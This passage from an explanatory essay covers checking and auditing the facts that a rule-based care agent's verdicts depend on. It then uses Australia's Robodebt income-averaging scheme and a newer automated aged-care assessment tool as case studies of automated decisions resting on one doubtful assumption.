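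The past cases used for calibration must also resemble the new ones. When Kaur and colleagues calibrated the method on puzzles with one to five steps, accuracy was 65% at five steps but 0.5% at 15. When they calibrated it on one-step puzzles alone and used simpler examples in the prompt, accuracy at five steps fell to 50%. A care agent calibrated on routine requests for information could be just as unreliable in its first emergency.

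### Facts that many verdicts share

Checking `health_info(insulin_use)` had zero value in the insulin case, but the fact applies to every resident who uses insulin. Suppose the organisation saves it in a shared library, and 6,000 later cases involve disclosing insulin use when there is no emergency. In each case, the program forbids the disclosure only because of this fact. If the fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong verdicts is 120, and one check could prevent them all.

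The errors would not be spread evenly, however, because this source has a 98% chance of causing no wrong verdicts and a 2% chance of causing 6,000. A reviewer's mistake would spread just as widely, so a heavily reused fact should have a second reviewer even when both people are quite sure. By contrast, `safer_option(tell)` depends on the particular ambulance and neighbour, so the organisation should not reuse it.

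Reviewers will still miss some errors, so the organisation also needs a way to find old verdicts that relied on a given fact. For each verdict, it can save the version of the rules, the facts the program treated as true, where each came from, and the relevant facts it treated as false. The false facts are easy to forget, but a log without them would not connect the original "permitted" to the missing `safer_option(tell)`. Tracing back from the verdict through the rules produces the complete list of relevant facts, both true and false.

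When someone corrects a fact, the system can find every verdict whose record includes that fact and rerun those cases under the rules that applied at the time. Unchanged verdicts can stand, but a person should review any that change before the organisation acts on them, because two errors may have cancelled out and made the old verdict right.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a large number of verdicts depend on one doubtful assumption. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a total for the whole year. The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but if someone did not explain a difference,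 the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the period.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December, then stopped work and received benefits from January to June. If the employer had reported the earnings as covering the whole year, the system would spread them over 26 fortnights and treat the student as earning A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, when the true figure was zero. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings across a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year.

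In a rule program, the assumption would look like this:

```
income(P,F,T/N) :- total_pay(P,T), fortnights(P,N),
                   in_period(P,F), not explained(P).
```

The rule sets a person's income in each fortnight of the period to the total divided by the number of fortnights, unless the person has explained the difference. The condition `not explained(P)` treats silence as if the person had nothing to correct. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many of those affected had moved, no longer checked their government accounts or did not understand what the letter required.

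Replying did not always help either. Some people logged in and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, without warning that the system would then average it. The department had asked about the total, which was often not in dispute, when the debt depended on how much the person had earned in each fortnight.

Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible, and deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. A whistleblower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* said staff were not allowed to check the automated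 results against evidence people had already supplied. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside on appeal because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging in other cases. It reopened the other verdicts that depended on the same assumption only after a Federal Court case in November 2019. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

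The scheme involved no language model, and better fact-checking alone would probably not have prevented it. The pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The people in charge had reason to doubt the assumption but kept using it, partly because they expected it to save money. A value-of-checking formula would have offered little protection if the same people had given little weight to the harm of wrongly demanding money from someone.

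The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data, publish the rules that automated systems apply, and give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed. It also proposed an outside body with the power to audit automated decisions.

Australia has since introduced another tool whose results human assessors cannot override. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory in aged care since November 2025, sets a person's funding level from information the assessors collect. Some people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết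 định hành chính* reports that in November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. A bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the reasons and guarantee a right of review was still before the House of Representatives.
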